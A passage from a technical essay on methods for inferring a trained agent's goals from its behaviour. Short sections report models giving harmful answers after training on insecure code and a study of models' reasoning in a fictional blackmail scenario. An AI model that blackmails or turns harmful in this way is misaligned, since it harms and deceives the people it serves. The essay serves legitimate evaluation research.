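If an agent reaches the gem first in 62% of runs and c is 0.2, then p = (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 70%. The correction leaves an observed 50% unchanged and raises an observed 80% to 100%. It also increases the standard error, which for the 62% result with 1,000 runs goes from about 1.5 percentage points to about 2.6.

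The formula assumes that every run ends at one of the objects and that c is the same in both directions. Suppose an agent heading for the gem hits the line first 20% of the time, but an agent heading for the line hits the gem first only 10% of the time. The same 62% then gives p = 74%. If the second rate is 30% instead, p = 64%. A tester can check whether these rates differ by making each object invisible in turn, provided the agent pursues the one it can still see.

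The value of c is also specific to one set of levels. Applying 0.2 to the original 89% would give an impossible 115%, because those mazes had a different layout and Langosco and colleagues had already removed some of the contacts. An estimate above 100% can also mean that the agent avoids the other object. In some tests, agents trained on a red line went to it rather than to a blue or green one more than 80% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have treated the other line as a wall.

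### How many agents to train

Testing one agent on more levels measures that agent's preference more precisely, which is enough if the aim is to understand that agent. It does not show what the same training would produce with a different seed. The original preference for the gem had appeared with several seeds, but among 100 seeds, some capable agents had no preference.

Agreement among a few agents is weak evidence about how others trained the same way would behave. If five agents all prefer the gem, up to 45% of agents from the same training could still behave differently, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 100 agents agree, the limit falls to about 3%. The tester should also report each agent's results separately, since an average of 50% could come from agents with no preference or from two groups with opposite preferences.

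To look for rare cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one in 512 trained agents behaves this way, a tester who trains 100 has about an 18% chance of seeing one. Another agent performed worse than random movement when both lines used a single channel.

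Searching so many results will also turn up flukes. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its choices were so close to even that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed the cycle to chance. A strong preference over 1,000 levels is much harder to dismiss as chance.

### Larger agents

The maze agents are small, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek noted that repeating their experiment on the largest AI models would be infeasible. The closest tests on larger models use vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and a written instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several of these models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then tested them with each instruction paired with the other task's angle. π₀ attempted the task that matched the angle in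 99% of these runs, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on the same data, never did.

Being larger therefore did not prevent a model from following the wrong cue. SmolVLA's score also shows why ability should be measured separately. It completed the instructed task in only 10% of the conflict runs, compared with 62% with the familiar pairings, so a model that avoids the wrong task may still be unable to do the instructed one.

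Results also varied by seed here. One SmolVLA variant followed the camera angle in 17% of conflict runs on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across three seeds, so one trained model must have followed the angle about half the time and the other two almost never. The strength of the cue also made a difference on a physical robot, where another variant followed a misleading cup colour in 17.5% of trials, but in every trial when a towel in the background gave the same misleading signal. Gerigk and colleagues trained only one model for each of these two conditions, so part of that gap may come from the seed.

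Interpreting a conflict in a larger agent can require more than one environment variant. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the object that a robot had to fetch with another object. Five of six models reached almost exclusively for the place where the requested object had been in training. The models might have linked that place to the scene or to the words of the instruction. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. Three models still went to the usual place for that scene, while the other three mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training.

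The sixth model in the first test, π₀.₅, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. In two of the five tasks, that object was now in a place the model had learned to reach in another task, so some of these successes could have come from repeating the learned movement. Excluding those successes left 29. As with accidental contact in the maze, reaching an object did not by itself show that the model was pursuing it.

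For language models, the evidence on seeds is mixed and does not come from tests of goals. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds per model, and checked whether they began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Two models showed a statistically significant effect on both seeds, and three showed it on only one seed. In those three, the effect was in the same direction on both seeds, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

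Other work finds more agreement between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models and found that training was highly consistent, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found that larger models' predictions of the next piece of text grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models did not. Larger models may therefore differ less between seeds in some ways. But models that make similar predictions may still choose differently when goals conflict. The maze agents had all learned to reach the yellow line, and their differences appeared only when Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed it.

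## Accounting for the states the agent itself chooses to visit

An agent's actions help determine which states it reaches. A fixed set of test states, such as screenshots from recorded runs, may therefore include states the agent never reaches and omit ones it does.

### The state distribution of a policy

The state distribution of a policy measures how often each state occurs when that policy chooses the actions:

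d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values of d add up to 1 across all states. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent starts at a junction with a room on each side and stays in whichever room it enters. If the agent always goes left, d is 0.1 for the junction, 0.9 for the left room and 0 for the right room. A tester who takes half the test states from each room gives half the weight to a room this agent never enters.

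*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the same formula for state-action pairs. A policy's expected return is its average reward under the resulting distribution, divided by 1 − γ. If the left room gives 1 point per step, the agent that goes left earns 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 points. The distribution therefore determines how well a policy does on any candidate goal that assigns rewards to states and actions.

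Suppose the right room contains a yellow gem and a red line, and the left room contains an exit. The agent turns left in 95% of runs. On screenshots from the right room, it moves towards the gem 80% of the time. A test on these screenshots would show a strong preference for gems, but in 1,000 real runs the agent would face that choice only about 50 times. The test measures behaviour in states the agent rarely reaches, where it may have had little training. The fixed CoinRun images that Langosco and colleagues used to compare value estimates carry a similar risk. Testing only the right room also misses what the agent does in the left room, which may be better evidence of its goal.

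The 950 runs that ended at the exit are data too. The agent may prefer the exit to either object, turn left out of habit, or be avoiding the line. To test the last explanation, the tester can remove the line and run the agent again. If it now usually turns right, it was avoiding the line. If it still turns left, the conflict probably had little to do with its choice. A tester should report both how often the agent reached the conflict and what it chose there. Dropping the other runs would repeat the mistake in the shape-bias formula, which ignores answers that match neither cue.

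### How small differences compound

A tester might compare the agent's actions in recorded states with those that a candidate goal recommends. Even with 99% agreement, the agent may depart from the goal's recommendations at least once in most long runs. If it has an independent 1% chance of departing at each step, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a departure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of runs, it may end up in states that the recording does not contain.

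Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for policies that learn by copying an expert. They showed that the bound on the extra cost of such errors grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result for a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If the learner errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, then

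learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The learner can make its first error at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. That error can lead it into states where it has never seen the expert act, so it can go on making errors for up to T steps. Multiplying these three factors, T, ε and T, gives the bound of εT².

Suppose ε is 0.1% and every step after the first error is also wrong. Over 100 steps, the learner makes 4.9 errors on average, compared with the 0.1 expected from its error rate on the expert's states. Over 200 steps, it makes 18.8, nearly four times as many.

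The growth is slower when mistakes are easy to correct. Ross and colleagues proved that if one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert finishes the task, the learner's extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits. In an open maze, a wrong move usually adds two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. In a game where one mistake is fatal, a wrong move can forfeit the rest of the run. The growth can be much faster with continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some seemingly harmless settings the loss can be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's states.

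The error rate may also change during a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that language models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before answering reduced it. A tester who measures errors only after error-free histories will therefore underestimate how often such an agent errs in its own runs.

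Low agreement can also mislead, because agents with the same goal may act differently. If two routes to the coin are equally short, an agent that takes one may disagree at most steps with a recording of the other.

### Shortcuts that the policy itself creates

One way to find candidate goals is to list what was true in the training levels whenever the agent received its reward. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, showed that this list can be incomplete, because an agent's policy can create correlations that the levels do not contain. They call this policy confounding.

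In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns 1 point for the right goal and loses 1 for the wrong one, with a small penalty per step. At first it has to remember the signal. Once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location reveals what the signal was, so it can forget the colour. Nothing in the maze itself links the upper path to green, so an agent moving at random would be there equally often after either signal.

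Suau and colleagues tested this with three small environments, each with a change that pushed the agent off its usual path.

| Environment | What the agent needs to know | Shortcut on its usual path | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The colour of the signal | Its location | Ice makes it slip onto the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has collected the key | Its location | It starts near the door without the key |
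| Diversion | Its row and column | Its column alone | A barrier forces it into the other row |

They trained agents with two standard methods, PPO and DQN, using 10 random seeds. PPO learns only from runs of the current policy, while DQN learns from a store of past experience. The PPO agents' return in the changed environments rose early in training, then fell as they settled on one route. The DQN agents performed optimally in both the original and changed environments, as long as the store was large. In the Frozen T-Maze, storing the last 100,000 steps was enough, but performance in the changed maze declined when the store held only the last 10,000.

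More varied experience usually helped. When DQN agents with the small store kept taking random actions 10% of the time, they could still handle the ice. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also worked in the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues ran what was in effect a cue-conflict test. They gave the PPO network its last ten observations with the signal switched from green to purple and the location unchanged, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a large effect at the top right of the maze. After 100,000, it had no effect there but a strong one at the start. By then, a tester who tried the switch in only one of these places would conclude that the agent follows the signal if that place was the start, or location if it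 was the top right.

A shortcut of this kind can also look like a goal, so a tester needs to run both signals to distinguish the two. Suppose an agent sees the green signal, slips onto the lower path and walks to the purple goal. The tester might infer that it prefers purple. If it sees the purple signal, slips onto the upper path and walks to the green goal, a habit based on location fits both runs, while a preference for purple fits only the first.

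A change in the training method may reduce the problem. In *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), agents trained on raw estimates of return failed away from their usual paths, while agents trained on advantages coped. An advantage here is an action's expected return minus the policy's average return from similar-looking states. Training on advantages gives more weight to rare situations, which break the false correlation. PPO normally uses advantages too, so they don't fully prevent the problem, and Suau found that details such as the number of steps in each update also matter.

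Imitation learning has a similar failure. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light. This works well on the recordings, but when the network itself drives, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that waits for the light never brakes.

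They cite driving results from another team that fit this account. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99, but had almost twice as many collisions when driving, 6.5 against 3.4. In causal confusion the misleading correlation comes from the expert's behaviour, whereas in policy confounding it comes from the agent's own. In both cases, a test on held-out states from the same recordings will not reveal the problem, because the correlation holds there too.

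To address this, De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs, then let it act with different sets ignored. On two simple control tasks, tens of runs were enough to identify the inputs that mattered.

### Letting the agent run freely

The most direct remedy for a fixed test set is to change the level and let the agent run from its usual start, as Suau and colleagues did with the ice. The agent then reaches each state through its own actions, so its history is genuine.

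The drawback is that many runs may never reach the conflict. In the example with the two rooms, 1,000 runs produce about 50 choices. If 80% are for the gem, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if every run had produced a choice. Reducing the error to 1.3 points would take about 20,000 runs.

The runs that reach the conflict may also be unrepresentative. Perhaps the agent enters the right room only when it can see the gem from the junction. Its 80% preference would then apply only to levels where the gem is visible from there, and it might choose differently in other levels. Running more levels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. The tester can compare the levels in which the agent entered the room with those in which it didn't, or open the walls so that the agent sees both objects from the start.

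### Starting the agent in a chosen state

If the tester places the agent directly in the right room, every run includes the conflict. This also makes it easy to expose some shortcuts, as starting the agent near the door did in Key2Door. But the agent may be incompetent in a state it would not have reached by itself.

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) measured this by starting simulated robots in the middle of other agents' successful runs. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed in 3.9% of ordinary runs but in 81.6% of runs that began in another PPO agent's state. Success was possible from nearly all of these states, since the other agents had continued successfully from them. The agents failed because different agents balanced the robot in different postures. With a four-legged robot that falls less easily, the failure rate rose only from 1.0%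 to 3.5%.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studied Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by moving along line segments. Just marking one segment as already complete at the start cut the agent's score by about a factor of ten, although it left the agent less to do. After edits of this kind, or when it started in a random place, the agent often stood still. Agents trained on these two changes scored 77% and 90% of the ordinary score, so the changed games were playable.

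Witty and colleagues distinguish states that the agent could reach by acting differently from states that can be reached only by editing the game. Their agent's runs ended sooner after edits than after random moves or a handover from another player. A tester should therefore prefer starting points that the agent could reach itself, for example by letting it play normally and then making it take a few random actions. The tester can also treat a low value estimate from the agent as a warning. In Lan and colleagues' humanoid tests, one group of agents' estimates averaged about 590 in their own states, 305 in other agents' states where they succeeded and 103 in those where they failed.

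A tester who places an agent with memory in a suitable position must also give it a suitable history. If the Frozen T-Maze agent is placed halfway along the upper path with an empty memory, it has never seen a signal, so its choice cannot show whether it would have followed one. However, the agent may respond to flaws in the history the tester supplies.

Language models sometimes notice that text in their side of a conversation is not their own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that contradicted models' usual preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games from a model that favours indie games. When the insertion was a complete earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign in 28% of cases. Asked directly, it identified inserted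 text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the type of insertion, and never claimed that text was inserted when it was not. Mismatched style mainly affected whether models noticed the text, and mismatched preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it. A tester who supplies a history should check that the agent behaves normally when the history contains nothing unusual.

### Branching from a recorded run

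In branching, the tester lets the agent run normally, saves the state and memory at some point, and continues from there many times. This avoids inventing a history for the agent, so the tester can attribute differences between branches to what happens after the save point.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used this method on language models' written reasoning in a fictional scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, to test whether a sentence expressing doubt, for example, would change the decision. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other runs had little effect. When the researchers sampled continuations from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Text that the agent would not have produced can therefore make a factor look less important than it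 is.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. To measure the importance of each sentence, Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations per sentence for 20 recorded runs per model. At 50 sentences per run, that is 100,000 continuations per model. A tester can avoid most of this computation by branching only at points where the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

Branches also need a control, since two continuations may differ by chance. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) paused software-repair agents partway through a task, restored the files, and continued with either a different language model or the same one. After an early switch to a larger model, only 3% of the states in the old recording still applied. Even with the same model and the randomness setting at zero, at least 90% of branches diverged in one configuration and about half in another. Only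 divergence beyond this baseline is evidence that switching models had an effect.

Branching can start only from states that occur in the agent's runs. If the agent never enters the right room, the tester has no recording of that room to branch from. The tester can still pause the agent at the junction and change a part of the maze it has not yet seen. This creates a conflict ahead of the agent without contradicting its memory.

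### Reweighting recorded runs

Sometimes running the agent is too dangerous or expensive, as with an untested self-driving car, and the tester has only logs from an older system. Reweighting, also known as importance sampling, estimates how the new policy would perform by giving more weight to recorded runs that it would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of

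(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the old policy takes it)

If the ratio is 2 at each of 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million. This can happen when the old policy chooses between two actions at random and the new one always takes the same action. Only about one recorded run in a million then matches the new policy throughout, and the rest have a weight of zero. With 10,000 recorded runs, there is a 99% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero, however well the new policy really performs. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

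*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by weighting individual steps. Each step's weight is how often its state and action occur together under the new policy, divided by how often they do in the logs. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in a room and the old one spent 5%, steps in that room count double, however long the run. The tester now has to estimate the new policy's state distribution without running it, which is difficult. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) also found, in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, that weighting by steps does not always reduce the variance for runs of limited length.

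No weighting can recover what the logs omit. If the old policy never entered the right room, the logs contain no steps there to weight, and recording more of its runs will not help. Li and colleagues call states and actions that the new policy often visits but the logs barely cover audit blind spots. Their remedy is to add a limited number of new runs, called probes, aimed at these gaps. They choose the probes to reduce

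Ψ = sum of d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where d is the new policy's distribution and q is that of the logs and probes combined. The smallest possible value is 1, when the two match. Suppose the new policy divides its time equally between two rooms and the logs divide theirs 99% to 1%. Ignoring differences in actions, Ψ is 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01, or about 25. If half of the combined data came from probes that stayed in the second room, Ψ would fall almost to 1. Li and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the estimate is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs, so filling the gap is worth far more than doubling the logs.

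A real probe also has to pass through the states on the way to the second room, so the tester can choose only among distributions that some policy could produce. Li and colleagues include this restriction in their calculation. Their method improved performance estimates in a grid world, a lunar-landing game and a driving study based on real traffic recordings. To use it to study goals, a tester would have to score the same runs under each candidate reward function.

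Reweighting is particularly hard for language-model agents. Gonuguntla points out that their actions are free text, so the old model may have almost no chance of producing what the new one would write. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a simulator from the logs and running the new agent inside it. However, *Deep SPI* (2025) explains that a learned simulator's predictions can become unreliable when a policy differs substantially from the one that produced the logs.

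## Scoring a whole trajectory when no single step has a label

After a run, the tester has a list of states and actions to turn into evidence about goals. A step such as "left" matches no particular goal, so the tester has to compare it with what an agent pursuing each candidate goal would have done in the same square. The step is evidence for the gem only if an agent seeking the gem would have been more likely to take it than an agent seeking the line.

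How strongly a trajectory supports a goal also depends on what else the agent could have done. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze and asked which of three marked places it was heading for. In one maze, the dot went around a solid wall, and people rated places A and B about equally likely until it had passed the wall. In another, the dot took the same path, but the wall had a gap that offered a shorter way to B. People now thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

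### Objects reached, return and likelihood

The simplest scoring rule records which object the agent reaches first, as Langosco and colleagues did with the yellow gem and the red line. It gives one answer per run and needs no assumptions about how the agent chooses its route. But it counts accidental contact as a choice and gives no answer when the agent reaches neither object. It also cannot test a goal such as "move right", which has no object to reach.

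A tester can instead calculate the return the run would have earned under each candidate goal. This works for any goal written as a reward function, but an agent can score well on some goals by accident. Suppose a level has four possible routes. Goal A gives 2 points on every route, while goal B gives 1 point on the route the agent took and nothing on the other three. The run earned more on A, yet an agent pursuing A would have had no reason to prefer this route. Dividing each return by the highest possible return for that goal doesn't help, since the run then scores 100% on both.

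*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) explains the correction. In a common model of behaviour, the probability that an agent takes a trajectory is proportional to exp(return), so the tester divides the observed trajectory's exp(return) by the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories. In the example, the observed route then has a probability of 1/4 under goal A and e / (e + 3), or 48%, under goal B, which makes it about 1.9 times as likely under B as under A.

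This corrected score is a likelihood, the probability of the observed trajectory if the agent had that goal. The sum over all trajectories is hard to estimate in larger environments, but if a tester can work out how good each action is, they can calculate a likelihood one step at a time.

### Working backwards from a run to a goal

Baker and colleagues call this method inverse planning. The tester first works out how good each action is in each state for an agent with a given goal. In their mazes, each straight step cost 1 until the dot reached its goal, so the value of an action was minus the expected cost of the rest of the journey. A noisy-rational model, which has the same form as the error-prone agent of Skalse and colleagues, then turns these values into probabilities:

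P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

Here β again sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Suppose the agent can either stay on the shortest path or make a move that adds two steps. With β = 1, it stays on the shortest path with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%. With β = 0.5 the probability is 73%, and with β = 0 the agent chooses at random.

Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the likelihood of the run. Chance events in the environment, such as slipping on ice, are equally probable under every goal and cancel out. The tester also needs a prior, the probability of each goal before the run. Bayes' rule then gives

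P(goal | run) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | state 1, goal) × P(action 2 | state 2, goal) × …

Suppose a run has 12 steps, and the routes to goals A and B are the same for the first seven. From step 8 onwards, each step the agent takes has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B. The first seven steps have the same probability under both goals, so they don't change the odds. The last five multiply the odds of A over B by (0.8 / 0.3)⁵, or about 135. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 99.3% after the run. If B was ten times as likely beforehand, it is 93%.

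These odds depend heavily on how reliable the tester assumes the agent is. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, the same five steps shift the odds by a factor of only 7.6. A tester can estimate β without knowing which goal is right by using levels where all the candidate goals recommend the same actions. The agent may make more mistakes in unfamiliar levels, though, so the tester should also try lower values of β.

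An agent may also change its goal partway through a run. Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with several models. A model with one fixed goal could treat a detour only as noise, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82. A model that allowed the goal to change occasionally reached 0.97. A crude rule that considered only the dot's last move reached 0.96, but it failed when that move fitted both A and B. In those cases, people still rated A nearly twice as likely if the dot had earlier gone around the wall instead of through the gap. These correlations measure agreement with human judgement, not how often the method identifies the true goal of a trained network.

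The noisy-rational model can fit a language-model agent poorly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, fitted a version of it to the moves of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. Their version inferred how much gpt-oss-20b valued each state and compared only the states one move away. It predicted 45.2% of held-out moves when gpt-oss-20b reasoned first and 29.2% when gpt-oss-20b had to answer at once, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The method recovered much more structure from an optimal planner's moves, so the poor fit was probably due in part to the language model's own choices. When the fit is this weak, large odds from a few steps could mostly reflect the tester's assumptions.

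Language models can also express one action in many ways. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the exponential formula from axioms and warns against using it when actions are correlated. For example, if an agent is indifferent between deleting a file and keeping it, the formula gives each a probability of 1/2. But if the tester lists three commands that delete the file and one that keeps it, the formula gives deletion a total probability of 3/4. The tester should therefore group commands with the same effect before applying the formula.

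### What to count as one observation

Multiplying the steps' probabilities treats each mistake as independent. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that this is wrong for people, whose departures from the best action are related over time. The same is probably true of a network with a habit, such as following the left-hand wall. In the 12-step example, the agent may have made only one real choice, at step 8, and then followed a corridor. That choice alone shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7, not 135. The paper instead assigns probabilities to whole policies, so that an early quirk changes what the tester expects later, but this is much harder to compute.

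It is safer to count results by level than by step. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an analysis of the agent trained to find cheese near the top-right corner, points out that each maze has at most one decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Suppose an agent chooses the gem in 60 of 100 levels and takes 12 steps in each. Counting levels gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, while treating all 1,200 steps as separate trials would give a misleading 1.4. Repeating a level adds no information if neither the policy nor the level is random, because the run will be identical.

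If the question is what a training method produces, each trained agent counts as one observation. Suppose ten agents play 100 levels each, and five choose the gem in 90% of their levels while the other five choose it in 30%. The average is 60%. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, but calculating it from the ten agents' scores gives 10 points.

The same principle applies to measurements within a run. Okcu and colleagues measured the language model's preferred move at 98,310 points in its reasoning, but those points came from only 95 trajectories, so they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole trajectories.

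### Comparing a goal with a reflex

Inverse planning always favours some goal on the list, even if the agent is wandering aimlessly. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, added a rival explanation without goals. A device, in their terms, is a fixed set of reflexes that chooses each move from the type of square ahead and the previous move, for example "if there is a wall in front, turn right". They averaged the likelihood of a run over all the candidate goals, and separately over all possible sets of reflexes. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

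P(goal-seeking | run) = goal likelihood / (goal likelihood + reflex likelihood)

Their goal-seeking agent takes a wrong action with probability ε, and they averaged over every value of ε instead of choosing one. This changes the result of the 12-step example. Suppose every square allows four moves and each goal recommends exactly one. The agent follows A's recommendation at all 12 steps, but B's only at the first seven. The odds in favour of A are then about 192,000 to 1, compared with 243 to 1 if the first seven steps are left out. The shared steps now matter because they are evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes, which makes five mistakes in a row under goal B much less plausible.

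Langosco and colleagues used this comparison in 2022 to define goal misgeneralization formally. An agent meets the definition if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and goal-seeking explains its runs better than reflexes do. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four types of run. The scores are negative logarithms of the likelihoods, so a lower score means a better fit.

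| Type of run | What the agent does | Goal-seeking score | Reflex score | P(goal-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Takes the shortest path to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Moves at random from a new start unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
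| Robust | Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison separates capable runs from the failed one, but the tester needs the intended reward or the probabilities of the individual goals to tell the misgeneralizing agent from the robust one. Langosco and colleagues generated the runs with simple rules, so they checked the comparison on clear cases, not on trained networks.

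A low probability of goal-seeking doesn't mean reflexes explain the run well. Guessing each of 50 moves from four options would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69, the same as the reflex model's score for the capability failure. In Orseau and colleagues' run of 100 random moves, the reflex model scored 141.6 and the goal-seeking model 144.1. That gave reflexes a probability of 92%, but guessing would have scored better, at 138.6. A tester should therefore include random movement as a third explanation.

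The result also depends on which goals the tester allows. In another run, the agent headed for one balloon, then turned back for a different one. With a single fixed goal, the goal-seeking model scored 92.1, worse than the reflex model's 64.5. With a goal that could change, it scored 30.3. Similarly, a capable agent with a mistaken belief about the maze could look like a device.

The calculation is impractical in large environments because the tester has to list the goals and solve a separate planning problem for each one. This is quick in a 20-by-20 grid, which has at most 400 squares, but a game such as CoinRun has far more states. Langosco and colleagues considered training a new agent on each candidate goal and using its runs to estimate the likelihood, but judged this intractable. Each agent took them roughly 30 hours of processor time to train, so even 400 goals would take about 12,000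 hours. A tester can still use the method with a short list of goals and a maze small enough to solve.

### How much of the path a tester needs to see

In 2026 several groups measured how accurately a method can infer a goal from part of a run. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 destinations. Inverse planning, with a prior based on each pedestrian's past visits, identified the destination in 34.8% of cases from the first half of the path, 67.7% from the first 90% and 93.1% from the whole path. Past visits alone gave 12.3%. Inverse planning assumes that agents take nearly the shortest route, as the simulated pedestrians did, so it would probably do worse on agents that take less direct routes. A neural network trained on the same data did slightly better from the first half of the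 path (36.3%) but was right in only 55.6% of cases from the whole path.

Other tasks reveal the goal earlier. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) first calibrated a noisy-rational model on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. The model inferred the targets of movements with 74.6% accuracy from a quarter of the path, 91.2% from half and 98.7% from three quarters. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) used sequences of everyday actions, such as opening a bottle, which are more informative about a goal than a step such as "left". It reported 67.2% accuracy from a quarter of the sequence and 81.4% from three quarters. A simple model given only the names of the actions did almost as well with a quarter of the sequence.

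How much of the path a tester needs therefore depends on where the routes separate. In the 12-step example, the first half of the path contains no evidence about A and B, and the first two thirds contain only one informative step. When comparing two goals, a tester should report how many steps the agent took after the routes separated.

A tester might also give the log to a language model and ask it to name the goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tried this on standard planning problems, showing each model a random selection of the agent's actions in their original order. The paper compared the models with a method that counts landmarks, which are actions that any agent pursuing a given goal must take at some point.

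| Method | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the method rated most likely, which favors methods that name many goals. Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method named 1.3. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the flat result for GPT-4o suggests a useful check. A tester who relies on a language model to read logs can add actions a few at a time and see whether the model's accuracy improves.

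## Ruling out missing abilities and false beliefs

The scoring methods compare what an agent did in a run with what it would have done if it were pursuing each candidate goal, so they depend on assumptions about what the agent knew and how well it could plan. An agent that walks past the coin may have a different goal, hold a false belief about the level, or lack an ability it needs to reach the coin.

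### Why behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate these explanations. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner makes the pair fit, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

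For example, one could explain the CoinRun agent's behavior by supposing that it wants the coin but always plans by running right, or equally well by supposing that it wants to avoid the end wall and plans the same way. Observing more levels doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every state. Amin and Singh could remove most of the ambiguity by changing the environment, but only because they assumed that the agent behaves optimally.

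Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward function may not exclude these explanations, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they found three contrived pairs that are very simple by this measure.

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Outputs the observed policy, whatever the reward |
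| 1 for the action the agent takes in each state, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
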